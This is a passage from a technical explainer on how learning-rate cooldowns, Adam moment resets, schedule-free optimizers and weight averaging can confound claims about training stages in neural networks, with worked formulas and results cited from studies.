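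| Benchmark | Ordinary data in cooldown | Improved data in cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 40.0 | 52.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge, in English) | 44.6 | 50.9 |
| MATH (competition math) | 5.1 | 5.4 |

Both versions had the learning rate decay, so the difference between the columns comes from the data. Someone who saw only the second version might attribute a new mathematical ability to the decay.

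Changing the batch size can mislead in the same way. When Hu and colleagues doubled the smaller MiniCPM model's batch from two to four million tokens during its constant-rate phase, the loss fell suddenly. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the gradient noise, which in the one-weight example lowers the excess loss about as much as halving the learning rate. The second phase of the dense LLM-jp-4 model used more code and mathematics and a batch four times as large, so comparing it with the first phase can't isolate the schedule's effect.

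The simplest remedy is to keep the parent run's data mixture and batch size in every branch. Studying the effect of the data change as well requires four continuations from each checkpoint, one for each combination of old or new data with a constant or falling learning rate.

It would not be enough to run one continuation that changes only the data and another that changes only the rate, because the two effects are not additive. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this on a model with 630 million parameters that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. Its continued training included a fixed amount of mathematical text, either all at the end or mixed with web text over a longer period. Mixing gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the rate decayed throughout, but keeping the mathematics for the end did better at a constant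 rate. The same reversal appeared in a model with a different architecture.

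## Resetting Adam's moment estimates

The cooldown branches in the previous section restart from saved weights and optimizer state. A different control is to clear some or all of Adam's moment estimates while keeping the weights, data and learning rate the same. Researchers can use this reset to test whether a change during training depended on gradients from earlier steps. A constant-rate run can't test this, because Adam's steps vary even when the learning rate is constant.

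### How old gradients scale new updates

Adam's average of squared gradients covers about the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, or 1,000 at the common setting β₂ = 0.999, so gradients from before a transition still affect the size of updates after it.

The first section worked through the burst of large updates that follows a sudden rise in the gradient. A sudden fall slows training down instead, and the effect lasts longer. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 10 for a long time and drops to 1 when the network completes some transition. After k more steps the second moment is

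v = 1 + 99 · 0.999ᵏ,

and the update, which would be η if Adam had adjusted fully, is only 0.11η after 100 steps, 0.16η after 1,000 and 0.41η after 3,000. It takes about 3,500 steps to get back to half of η. That is much longer than the nominal memory, because the old squared gradients are a hundred times larger than the new ones and still dominate the average when most of their weight has gone.

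On a training curve, this slow movement could look like a plateau between two stages. Resetting the second moment just after the gradient drops would immediately restore full-size updates. If the plateau then ended early, stale moment estimates had been prolonging it. In the opposite case, the gradient grows and the updates are temporarily too large. A reset when the gradient grows would remove this burst of large updates. If a structural marker still rose after the reset, the burst was not necessary for that rise.

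### The variants and their step sizes

A researcher can reset the first moment, the second or both, and can also reset the step counter t, which Adam uses to correct the two averages for having started at zero. Late in training, the corrections 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ are close to 1 and have little effect. After a moment reset, they affect the updates again only if the counter also returns to zero.

The simplest case to calculate is a constant gradient, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and both averages settled before the reset. If both moments go to zero and the counter keeps its large value, the update k steps later is

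η(1 − 0.9ᵏ)/√(1 − 0.999ᵏ).

The first update is 3.2η. The update size then peaks at about 6.6η at step 12, because the first moment recovers much faster than the second. It falls to 3.2η at step 100 and 1.3η at step 1,000. The first 1,000 updates total about 2,000η, twice the normal distance. If the step counter also returns to zero, the bias corrections cancel both factors in the formula, and every update has size η.

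Resetting only one moment is riskier because most implementations keep one step counter for both moments. The table gives the size of the first update after each kind of reset.

| Set to zero | Counter kept | Counter also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moment | 1.0η | 0.32η |
| First moment | 0.10η | 0.032η |
| Second moment | 32η | 10η |
| Both moments | 3.2η | 1.0η |

Only one of the six combinations that clear a moment leaves the step size unchanged. Clearing the second moment while keeping the first makes the updates too large, because it divides a full-size average by one near zero. Resetting only the counter has the opposite effect to clearing both moments without resetting the counter. The updates shrink to 0.15η at step 12 and recover over thousands of steps, like an accidental warmup. With a separate counter for each moment, every reset in the table gives a first update of exactly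 η.

Real gradients are mostly noise, and this makes even the clean reset less neutral than the table suggests. When a gradient has mean zero, its positive and negative values largely cancel in the first moment, and the typical update is well below η. If both moments and the counter are reset, the typical size k steps later is approximately

η√[(1 − β₁)(1 + β₁ᵏ)/((1 + β₁)(1 − β₁ᵏ))].

This is η at the first step, 0.33η at step 10 and 0.26η at step 20, compared with the normal 0.23η. The noisiest weights therefore move up to four times as far as usual for about 20 steps.

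### A reset that causes loss spikes

A reset can therefore cause the disturbance it is meant to test for. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an unintended case in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*. They studied training methods that keep only a fraction of a network's weights active and regularly swap some of them for inactive ones. The newly activated weights start with both moments at zero, while the network's shared step counter is already large. This is the 3.2η case, and the loss of a 240-million-parameter language model spiked sharply after each swap.

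Two comparisons suggest that the optimizer state caused the spikes. Removing weights without activating new ones produced no spikes. Activating new weights with preserved Adam state substantially reduced the spikes or eliminated them.

Their remedy is to give the new weights their own counter and to raise the learning rate for those weights linearly over a few steps, with 10 steps working best. In a 350-million-parameter model with half its weights active, this lowered validation perplexity from 24.71 to 22.52. The explicit warmup is necessary because resetting the counter does not by itself keep the early updates small: for a constant gradient the update is already η at the first step, and for a noisy one it starts high and falls. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe the reset as an implicit warmup, because the upper limit they derive for the update grows with the number of steps since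 the reset.

### Controls for the reset

Any difference between a reset branch and an unreset one could come from the jolt of the reset itself. One remedy is to repeat the reset at placebo times, away from the boundary under study. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, for example, induction heads start to form at step 8,500. A researcher who suspects that stale optimizer state sets this timing could reset at step 8,000 in one branch and at steps 3,000 and 4,000 in two others. By step 8,500, at least 4,500 steps have passed since the early resets, so the second moment is back to normal in those branches. If all three resets shift the onset of induction heads by a similar amount, the jolt is the likely cause, but if only the late one does, the optimizer state at the boundary matters.

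Raising the learning rate from near zero to its old value over about 20 steps, called a re-warmup, suppresses the large first updates. Both the reset branch and the unreset branch need the re-warmup, because low learning rates also reduce jitter and can lower the loss by themselves. A re-warmup can't fix a reset that keeps the old step counter, because the updates are still three times too large after 100 steps.

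A researcher should also be able to refill the averages before training resumes, by clearing both moments and the counter and then running a few hundred batches with the learning rate at zero. Adam would accumulate new estimates while the weights stay fixed. With 200 batches and roughly Gaussian gradients, error in the second moment would change each weight's step size by about 5 percent. Training would then restart without old gradients or a burst. The extra batches should come from outside the planned sequence, so that the reset and unreset branches still see the same data afterwards.

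Changing β₂ from the start of a run avoids the sudden disruption caused by a reset, because it changes how quickly Adam discounts past squared gradients without interrupting their running average. But it affects the whole run, whereas a reset can target a single stage boundary.

### Atari games and a loss function that changes on schedule

Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, tested resets in a setting where the loss function changes at known times. They trained Rainbow, a program that learns to play Atari games from rewards. Its network learns to match targets that come partly from a frozen copy of itself. Every K updates (8,000 by default), the program replaces the copy with the current network. This changes the loss function, but Adam's averages still come from gradients of the old one.

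Asadi and colleagues measured this mismatch using the cosine similarity between the first moment and the current gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over 12 games, it was 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after. They then reset both moments and the counter at each replacement, which improved the median score on the 12 games at every K they tried except 1, where Adam never has time to accumulate anything. Scores also improved on a larger set of 55 games.

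Resetting the second moment alone helped considerably, resetting the first alone did not, and resetting both worked best. Asadi and colleagues attribute this to how long old gradients affect each estimate. The first moment points in an unrelated direction after a replacement, but old gradients lose most of their weight in it within about 20 of the next several thousand updates. The second moment takes far longer to adjust.

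This is direct evidence that a stale second moment can hold back learning after a change in the loss function. The ranking of the partial resets is less certain, because their description doesn't specify how they handled the counter when resetting only one moment. That choice could make the step sizes differ widely for reasons unrelated to staleness, as the table above shows. They also used a stabilizing constant of 0.00015 in Adam's denominator, far above the usual 10⁻⁸, which would limit the largest updates.

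Another of their comparisons supports using placebo times. They reset Adam at random, with probability 1/K after each update, which kept the average number of resets the same. Random resets also improved performance, though less than resets at the replacements. Without this comparison, one might credit the timing with the whole improvement.

### Resets in language-model training

Language-model pretraining usually has one fixed loss function, so there is less reason to expect stale averages to do harm. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) found that whether they do harm depends on how precisely the computer stores them. Many training systems save memory by keeping the moment estimates in 16 bits or fewer. At β₂ = 0.999, each step changes the second moment so slightly that the new value often rounds back to the old one.

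They calculate that in BF16, a common 16-bit format, this happens on about 95 percent of steps. Because only the remaining steps have any effect, they estimate that the memory lengthens from 1,000 steps to more than 18,000. In 8-bit formats, the second moment barely changes once it reaches its normal size. It therefore helps to check the storage format before comparing a stage boundary with Adam's memory.

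The benefit of resets follows the same pattern. The table shows the validation loss of a 100-million-parameter model with different formats for the moment estimates. The rest of training used full precision, with no other correction for rounding.

| Storage of moment estimates | No resets | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.155 | 3.161 |
| BF16 | 3.181 | 3.158 |
| 8-bit | 3.193 | 3.159 |
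| 4-bit | 3.199 | 3.166 |

Resets recovered most of what the low-precision formats had lost. In full precision, resetting both moments every 1,000 steps made the final loss slightly worse, so stale state evidently wasn't hurting this model much overall. But we can't tell from the final loss whether the resets moved a stage boundary by a few hundred steps.

Topollai and Choromanska also made the averages stale on purpose, by randomly skipping updates to one of the moments after warmup while training a 60-million-parameter model. Skipping second-moment updates worsened the final loss gradually, while skipping first-moment updates was far more destabilizing. This is consistent with the Atari result, because continual skipping keeps the first moment out of date throughout training, whereas a single change in the loss function leaves it out of date for only about 20 steps.

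Other work uses resets as a training aid. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines momentum resets with periodic refactoring of the weight matrices. With both techniques, a one-billion-parameter model reached lower perplexity than with two popular memory-saving methods, while using about 25 percent less memory. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the resets. Topollai and Choromanska also cite SPAM, a 2025 variant of Adam that resets momentum to suppress loss spikes. If a supposed stage boundary coincides with a spike, a reset may remove the spike without affecting any structure in the network.

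None of these studies was designed to test training stages. They measured losses and game scores, not structural markers before and after a stage boundary.

### The same weights with a different history

*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, 2026) addresses the attribution problem more directly, because it changes the optimizer state while holding the weights fixed. Takahashi trained very small networks to compress two signals into two numbers and reconstruct both. Some networks came to favor one signal because it was clearer in their training inputs, others because errors on it were weighted more heavily. After 500 updates, one group reconstructed the signals about as well as the other.

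Takahashi then trained both groups for 10 updates under conditions that favored the other signal. In the group that had seen its signal more clearly, 67.5 percent of the networks switched to reconstructing the other signal better, while none in the other group did. Clearing Adam's state before those 10 updates almost removed the difference in how far the two groups moved.

Exchanging the moments between the groups showed that the second moments were responsible for the difference. The original difference was 0.197 on Takahashi's scale of relative accuracy. It was almost unchanged, at 0.198, when the groups exchanged first moments, but reversed to −0.127 when they exchanged second moments. When Takahashi forced all branches to move the same distance at each step, a similar difference of 0.191 shrank to 0.030. Takahashi does not treat this reduction as the share of the original difference that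 came from update size, because forcing equal distances changes the learning rule.

Two networks that look alike on the chosen measurements can thus respond to the same further training at different speeds because their second moments differ. For training stages, this would mainly threaten conclusions about timing, since the optimizer state changed how fast the networks adapted, but the difference between the groups had practically vanished after 500 updates.

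Resetting the optimizer state doesn't always remove an effect of history. At β₂ = 0.9, clearing the state made the groups differ more. With β₂ back at 0.999, a small difference grew again between 10 and 50 updates after the reset, which Takahashi attributes to the weights. A researcher should therefore measure a reset branch at several points, not only at the first checkpoint. The study has a single author, who states that generative AI proposed most of the experiment designs. Its networks are tiny, so independent replication in a transformer would make the result much more useful.

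### A proposed test of the 900-step boundary

The first stage boundary in Hoogland and colleagues' language model is at step 900, close enough to the 1,000-step memory of Adam's second-moment estimate that the optimizer may have caused it. Retraining the model with other values of β₂ would show whether the boundary moves when the memory's length changes. The design below is a proposal, and they did not run it.

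The coincidence alone is weak evidence, because an exponential average fades gradually and doesn't change abruptly when it reaches its nominal memory. Hoogland and colleagues also suggest that the plateau at this boundary may be more prominent because they cut the vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which makes each pair of tokens more frequent.

Optimizer state could still have an effect if the gradients are very large at the start of training, because they would stay in the second moment and keep later updates small. To illustrate, the last column of the table assumes a gradient of 10 for the first 100 steps and 1 after that.

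| β₂ | Memory in steps | Boundary if it scales with memory | Update size at step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 0.99η |
| 0.997 | 333 | 300 | 0.54η |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.35η |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 3,000 | 0.31η |

Lowering β₂ changes the updates a lot, but raising it changes them very little. Early in a run, Adam's correction for starting at zero already makes the second-moment estimate close to a plain average of all squared gradients so far, so a higher β₂ barely affects it. The runs with β₂ below 0.999 are therefore the informative ones. They are also closer to normal practice, since *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives 0.95 to 0.98 as the usual range for language models.

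That paper measures Adam's memory as a half-life, the number of training tokens after which a gradient's contribution has halved. For β₂ = 0.999 in this model, which processes about 102,000 tokens per step, the half-life is 693 steps, or 71 million tokens. Reporting the half-life in tokens would allow comparison with models that use other batch sizes.

Everything else should stay the same as in the original run, including the constant learning rate of 0.001 and the weight decay of 0.05. The markers are the step at which the bigram score reaches its minimum and the step at which removing the positional embedding begins to hurt performance. Both should be measured every 10 steps, because Hoogland and colleagues used checkpoints 100 steps apart for most of their analysis, and a boundary at step 90 would fall between them.

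If both markers stay near step 900 at every β₂, the second moment's memory does not set the boundary. If they come earlier at lower β₂, the optimizer state affects the timing. One possible reason is that the larger updates carried the weights along the same path faster. To check this, the researcher could repeat the β₂ = 0.99 run at a lower learning rate, chosen so that the total length of its updates by step 900 matches the original run's. If the markers return to about step 900, distance traveled explains the shift.

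The test would take little compute. Hoogland and colleagues report that a full run of 50,000 steps takes about six hours on one A100 graphics processor. Testing four values of β₂ with five seeds each, at 4,000 steps per run, would take 80,000 steps, or just under 10 hours. The matched runs and the LLC estimates would take additional time.

### Checkpoints saved without optimizer state

Some resets are unplanned. If a public checkpoint contains only the weights, anyone who continues training from it has to start a new optimizer, with both moment estimates and the step counter at zero. The first updates are then too large for many weights.

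A cooldown branch from such a checkpoint differs from the original run in both its falling learning rate and its missing optimizer state, so the original run can't serve as its control. The researcher needs a second branch from the same checkpoint that also starts with a new optimizer but keeps the learning rate constant. Refilling the moments at a zero learning rate would remove the initial burst from both branches. But it can't recover the old averages, so the researcher can't use these checkpoints to tell whether stale state influenced a boundary in the original run.

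Anyone who saves checkpoints for use in stage controls later should therefore include both moments and the counter. Hoogland and colleagues saved a snapshot of their language model every 10 steps, but they don't mention in their account of the training whether the snapshots include the optimizer state. For a model of 3.4 million parameters, storing it in 32-bit precision would add about 27 megabytes per checkpoint, or about 130 gigabytes for all 5,000. Saving the full state every 100 steps and only the weights in between would reduce that to about 13 gigabytes.

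## Schedule-free optimizers and weight averaging

Averaging the weights over many steps removes much of the jitter that a learning-rate cooldown would remove, while the steps stay large. A schedule-free optimizer builds such an average into training, so a run can produce a good model without a cooldown, and a researcher can check whether a training stage still appears. But an average responds slowly, so a sudden change in the network can look gradual and late.

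### Three copies of the weights

A schedule-free optimizer works with three versions of the weights, called x, y and z. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, writes the update as

yₜ = (1 − β)zₜ + βxₜ

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − γG(yₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − cₜ₊₁)xₜ + cₜ₊₁zₜ₊₁,

where γ is the learning rate and G is the step that a base optimizer, such as SGD or AdamW, computes from the gradient. The sequence z takes these steps at full size. The sequence x is a running average of z, and it is the model that the researcher evaluates and keeps. If cₜ = 1/t, every value of z so far counts equally. The optimizer takes its gradients at y, a mixture of the other two. With the typical setting β = 0.9, y is nine parts average and one part z.

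The method depends on this mixture. With β = 0, y equals z, and x is the average of the weights over an ordinary training run, starting from its first step. Defazio notes that this plain average converges very poorly on neural networks. Taking gradients near the average lets the average influence later updates.

### Noise late in training, instability at the start

The one-weight example from the first section shows why averaging can replace decay. At a learning rate of 0.1, with curvature h and noise variance σ² both equal to 1, jitter adds 0.0263 to the loss. Averaging the weight over T steps lets the random pushes largely cancel, and the excess loss falls to about

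σ²/(2hT),

which is 0.0025 for T = 200. That is the level that a cut in the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reaches. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the steps can stay large.

This calculation is for the plain average. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the MiniCPM team) analyzes the full schedule-free update on the same quadratic loss. It proves that the variance of x falls in proportion to 1/t if the learning rate is constant and low enough.

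Averaging does less to reduce instability at the start, and Defazio still recommends a warmup. One likely reason is that the averaging that steadies y has hardly begun when the loss surface tends to be sharpest. In the update equations with β = 0.95, the first step moves x half as far as z, so y moves by 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525 of a full step. By step 1,000, a new gradient immediately moves y by only 0.051 of a full step.

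### What a run without decay rules out

If a structural marker rises during a schedule-free run or a constant-rate AdamW run, learning-rate decay can't be the cause. Jitter may hide a weak marker in the AdamW run, but the schedule-free run's averaged weights x make such a marker easier to detect.

This control doesn't rule out warmup, which affected when induction heads formed in the constant-rate experiments. Schedule-free runs can have long warmups. *AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers on a 124-million-parameter language model over 16,000 steps. Its schedule-free AdamW run used the best settings from an earlier benchmark, including an 8,000-step warmup. Any stage in the first half of that run would occur while the learning rate was rising.

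### A jump at step 10,000

Suppose one weight in z is 0 until step 10,000, then jumps to 1 and stays there. With uniform averaging, its value in x is

xₜ = 1 − 10,000/t.

This is only 0.09 at step 11,000. It reaches 0.5 at step 20,000, twice the step of the jump, and 0.9 at step 100,000. If the run stops at step 40,000, x only reaches 0.75.

A marker can lag further behind z than the weights in x do. An attention score depends on the product of two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys. If both matrices jump in z at step 10,000, their product in x is a quarter of its final size at step 20,000 and doesn't reach half until about step 34,000. A marker that rises only when the score passes some threshold could then rise quickly, tens of thousands of steps after z changed.

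Actual delays are often shorter, partly because the weighting is not always uniform. Defazio's reference implementation weights each step by the square of the highest learning rate so far, so warmup steps count for less. With a linear warmup of 2,000 steps, the halfway point in the example moves from step 20,000 to about step 18,700. An optional setting also weights each step in proportion to its step number, so recent steps count for more.

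Feedback through y can shorten the delay much more. If the loss has a new minimum at 1, the gradients keep pushing z until y reaches 1. With β = 0.9 and x still at 0, that requires z to overshoot to 10, and the overshoot pulls x along quickly. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, show that x is a weighted average of past values of y, with more weight on recent steps when β is larger. If y jumps at step s and stays at its new value, their formula implies

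1 − xₜ ≈ (s/t)^(1/(1 − β)).

The table applies these formulas to a jump at step 10,000, ignoring warmup.

| Averaging | What jumps | Share of the jump in x at step 11,000 | Step at which x is halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | z | 9% | 20,000 |
| In proportion to step number | z | 17% | 14,100 |
| Uniform, β = 0.1 | y | 10% | 18,700 |
| Uniform, β = 0.9 | y | 61% | 10,700 |
| Uniform, β = 0.95 | y | 85% | 10,350 |

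A real change probably falls between the two cases. The optimizer limits how fast z can overshoot, and a flat direction may have no nearby minimum to pull y all the way across.

Researchers should therefore measure every structural marker on x, y and z. They need to save only y and z, because x = (y − (1 − β)z)/β. If a marker rises on y and only later on x, the gap is due to averaging, and y gives the better date for the change. If it rises on x but stays low and erratic on y and z, jitter is probably hiding the structure in y and z. A low score on z alone means little, since z can be far from any good solution while it overshoots. The LLC is safest to estimate at x, because jitter biases the estimate, but averaging may also delay any plateau in that curve.

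### Following the valley floor

Song and colleagues tested whether schedule-free training leaves any jitter for decay to remove. In river-valley terms, they tested whether x already follows the river along the valley floor. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model twice at a constant learning rate after warmup, once with AdamW and once with schedule-free AdamW, and tuned each run separately. They then ran short AdamW decays from checkpoints of both runs, lowering the rate from 10⁻⁴ to zero. The low starting rate let the weights settle onto the valley floor without moving far along it.

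The loss dropped sharply in the AdamW branches and hardly changed in the schedule-free branches. Adding a decay phase to schedule-free training didn't help, and neither did a further average of x. If low learning rates let the network learn something it otherwise couldn't, decay should have lowered the loss of the schedule-free model too. The result therefore favors noise removal as the cause of the disputed drop in loss during cooldown, at least for a small model and for the loss as a whole. Song and colleagues did not measure structural markers, so a change too small to affect the loss could still have occurred.

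Decay added nothing at β = 0.95, but it lowered the loss sharply at 0.1 and 0.5, where y also had a lower loss than x. Song and colleagues explain that a small β gives too much weight to early steps, so x lags behind the river. The table shows this delay at β = 0.1, where x takes until step 18,700 to get halfway. They also cite a schedule-free run by Hägele and colleagues, with β = 0.9 and a shorter memory for squared gradients, that ended with rising loss. A researcher could mistake such a rise for a late training stage.

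To remove this dependence, Song and colleagues changed the averaging coefficient to cₜ = (1 − β)C/t, where C alone sets how heavily the average weights recent steps. With C = 200, if y jumps at step 10,000, x covers half the jump in about 35 steps. This version lowered the loss at β = 0.95 and matched AdamW with a cosine schedule at a batch size of two million tokens, where the original version had done worse. It also suits stage research better, because changes in y reach x with little delay.

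For schedule-free gradient descent on a quadratic, Song and colleagues prove that training becomes unstable when curvature exceeds 2/((1 − β)γ), which at β = 0.95 is 20 times the limit for ordinary gradient descent. In small full-batch experiments, curvature at y rose to about this limit and stayed there. A plateau at that level reflects the choice of β and γ, so it is not evidence of a stage boundary.

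### ScheduleFree+ and AMUSE

Two papers from May 2026 extended the method to larger models and batches. ScheduleFree+ adds momentum to the base optimizer, an automatic learning rate and a delayed start to averaging. Defazio tested it on language models of 120 million to 2 billion parameters. Its advantage over linear decay was largest in long runs of 1,000 training tokens per parameter, which he ran for models of up to one billion parameters. At 120 million parameters, ScheduleFree+ reached the final loss of a linear-decay run in 31 percent less training time. With 100 tokens per parameter, it beat linear decay at every size except 2 billion, and with 20 it fell slightly behind for the larger models.

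Despite its name, ScheduleFree+ is a poor choice for experiments that need to exclude learning rate decay. Its automatic learning rate is roughly the gap between the current loss and an estimated minimum, divided by the size of the gradient. Defazio points out that this lowers the step size as training progresses. In the longest runs, β also rises from 0.8 to 0.965 on a fixed schedule. A researcher who wants to exclude decay should use the plain schedule-free update with a constant γ.

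Some of his other findings warn of artefacts that could also occur in the plain version:

- Averaging shrinks the weights. Weight decay holds z near the surface of a sphere, and the average of points on a sphere lies inside it. With ordinary weight decay, the norm of the average fell by roughly half before it stabilized. If Hoogland and colleagues' regression model were retrained this way, a collapse of normalization weights in x would count as a real change only if y and z showed it too.
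- Starting the average late creates a bump. Defazio recommends leaving averaging off for twice the length of the warmup, which lowers the final loss but can produce a "hump" in the loss curve when averaging begins. The researcher's own setting determines its position.

After the early part of training, the loss curves were very smooth. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, Defazio fitted a/√(t + b) + c to the loss from 5 to 15 percent of the way through the run and predicted the rest almost exactly. The network may still have gone through stages, because the fit leaves out the first 25 billion tokens, when induction heads would probably form, and averaging can smooth away a later bend in the curve.

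AMUSE combines schedule-free averaging with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Kim and colleagues found that this adjustment speeds up progress along the river but can also amplify jitter across the valley, which averaging suppresses. In language models with 124 million, 720 million and 1.3 billion parameters, AMUSE had lower validation perplexity than AdamW, schedule-free AdamW and Muon throughout training. At 720 million parameters, Muon with cosine decay needed 1.51 times as many steps to reach AMUSE's final perplexity. As in Song and colleagues' experiment, neither decay nor further averaging helped the AMUSE model much.

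AMUSE keeps the learning rate constant after warmup but raises β. In the 124-million-parameter run, β was 0.6 until warmup ended at step 4,000, then climbed to about 0.87 by step 16,000. A bend near step 4,000 could come from the end of warmup or the start of the rise in β. Muon with decay is the fair comparison for a stage control, because comparing AMUSE with AdamW would also change the base optimizer.

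### Averaged checkpoints as a virtual cooldown

A researcher can average the saved checkpoints from a constant-rate run to get a virtual cooldown without further training. In steep directions, checkpoints 500 steps apart are nearly independent, so averaging ten of them cuts the excess loss to about a tenth.

The averaging window can match a real cooldown. A linear cooldown of c steps from step s moves the weights about as far as the parent run gets by step s + c/2, and averaging the parent's checkpoints from s to s + c gives a model at about the same point. The window also limits how long the average lags behind the parent. With a 2,500-step window, the average reflects half of a jump at step 10,000 by step 11,250 and all of it by step 12,500. A longer window isn't always better, because if the path along the valley floor curves, the average of points on it lies off the floor.

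Kim and colleagues tried four ways of averaging checkpoints from constant-rate Muon runs with 124 million parameters. At 16,000 steps, all four methods lowered validation perplexity from 32.9 to about 29.9. The best method lowered perplexity by 2.9 to 3.0 points at each of four stopping points from 8,000 steps on, a steady gain that would be expected if averaging removes noise. A separately tuned Muon run with cosine decay reached 28.6, so averaging recovered roughly 70 percent of the difference between the constant-rate and decayed runs. Song and colleagues cite other work in which averaging at a constant rate matched decay, so the size of the remaining gap varies with the setup.

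### Averaging compared with real decay

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, published in October 2026, compares the methods more directly. EMA is an exponential moving average of the weights, in which older steps gradually lose influence. Hu and colleagues trained an image-generating diffusion model with 675 million parameters at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They ran independent 40,000-step branches from five checkpoints between steps 280,000 and 360,000, lowering the rate to 10⁻⁶ along a cosine in each. They compared the end of each branch with the constant-rate run at the same step. A separate schedule-free run used a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴.

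The table gives the results at step 400,000. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. All loss values use the same images and noise.

| Training and weights | FID | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, latest weights | 11.15 | not reported |
| Constant rate, EMA | 9.21 | 0.43738 |
| Decay branch, latest weights | 9.49 | 0.43696 |
| Decay branch, EMA | 9.12 | 0.43691 |
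| Schedule-free, x | 9.05 | 0.43461 |

Averaging the weights of the constant-rate run gave better images than decay without averaging in all five branches. But decay reached a lower loss, by about 0.1 percent. Combining decay with averaging gave better images than the averaged constant-rate run in four branches and slightly worse images in the fifth. The FID scores are averages over three rounds of image sampling, not three training runs, so differences of about 0.1 are weak evidence.

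Hu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why averaging can fall short. If a valley is less steep on one side, jitter carries the weights further in that direction, and their average settles away from the minimum. Their example is

f(x) = x²/2 + a(sin x − x),

which has its minimum at zero. With a = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and noise variance 1, the average settles at about 0.013. More averaging won't remove this offset, but lowering the rate will. Its cost here is tiny, about 0.0001 in loss compared with 0.026 from jitter. The offset alone may therefore not explain the gap in a real network, where decay also changes the path of the weights.

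The movement of the weights shows this difference. Over 1,000 steps after step 400,000, the constant-rate weights moved an average distance of 68 and their EMA moved 13, so most of the raw movement was jitter that averaging canceled. Hu and colleagues continued the decay branch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Its weights moved only 0.8, and its loss no longer improved, while the averaged constant-rate run and the schedule-free run continued to improve slowly.

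The schedule-free run also differed in what it learned. Its advantage in loss came mostly from a term that compares the model's internal features with those of another vision model, while its image-denoising error was almost the same. Ordinary AdamW became unstable at the same learning rate, so researchers can't use a constant-rate AdamW run to measure how much of the difference comes from the larger steps. In a separate benchmark that Hu and colleagues discuss, schedule-free training came last on the main measure in three of four diffusion tasks. On one of them it did well until the other optimizers entered their decay phase. A schedule-free run is therefore an additional training condition and may not match an ordinary run with decay removed.

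Because averaging differs from decay, a stage control that finds a marker in the averaged weights is more informative than one that doesn't. An average combines only weights that the parent run visited at its full learning rate. If a marker is clear in the average but absent from the parent's latest weights, decay wasn't necessary to produce it, and jitter was probably hiding it. If the marker is missing from the average but appears in a real cooldown branch, decay may have triggered it, or the average may have lagged behind or been off the valley floor. Trying several window lengths and averaging later checkpoints of the parent would test for lag.

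One way to limit compute is to average the parent run's checkpoints throughout training and run real cooldowns only where a marker is still absent or ambiguous in the averaged weights.

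## Comparing structural markers at equal token counts

Every schedule control produces a second run, and researchers usually compare its checkpoints with those from the original run that have trained on the same number of tokens. An experiment on a diffusion language model shows what this comparison can establish and how the rule for dating a marker can distort the result.

### Admissible text before frequent text

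A masked diffusion language model learns to restore text in which a mask symbol has replaced some tokens. It generates text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over many steps. Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* that such a model first learns which sequences are admissible (the support of the data) and only later how frequent each one is.

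Their argument concerns the ideal denoising process that the model learns to imitate. When the masked fraction σ is small, the probability of changing one token is roughly proportional to

σ^Δd × (frequency after the change / frequency before it).

Here d is the number of positions where the text differs from the nearest admissible text, Δd is the change in d, and the frequencies are those of the nearest admissible texts. Filling a mask with a suitable token lowers d by one, so that token's probability grows like 1/σ as σ shrinks, while the probability of every other fill becomes negligible. A model can therefore find the suitable tokens from rough orders of magnitude, but it needs accurate probabilities to rank them. The argument supports a prediction about the order of learning but not its timing, because it contains no learning rate. Müller and colleagues say that a theory of the training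 process is still needed.

To test the order, they trained a model with 170 million parameters on 354 million tokens of web text, using three seeds. Since nobody has a list of all admissible English, they searched held-out text for gaps between two given tokens, such as "the … of", and recorded which tokens occurred there. If "end", "rest" and "state" occurred, those are the candidates for that gap. They then measured three markers:

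- Support is how often the model scores a candidate above a token that never occurred in the gap but is about as common overall.
- Top-1 frequency is how often the model's highest-scoring candidate is the most frequent one.
- Pairwise ranking is how often the model puts two candidates in the order of their frequencies.

The transition for a marker M is the first checkpoint at which

M ≥ M₀ + 0.9(M_max − M₀),

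where M₀ is its starting score and M_max is its highest score in the run. In other words, the marker has made 90 percent of its peak gain. Support came first in every seed. It also came first in a synthetic language whose admissible sequences are known exactly.

### What a 384-step warmup should do

Because these transitions come early in training, Müller and colleagues checked whether they depend on the learning-rate schedule. They repeated the run with a 384-step warmup and a single seed, keeping the data, model and token window the same.

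The learning rate averages half its peak during a linear warmup. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) therefore convert T steps that include a W-step warmup to T − W/2 steps at the peak rate, which have the same accumulated learning rate. After a 384-step warmup, the run is 192 steps behind one that used the peak rate throughout, or 78.6 million tokens at 409,600 tokens per step.

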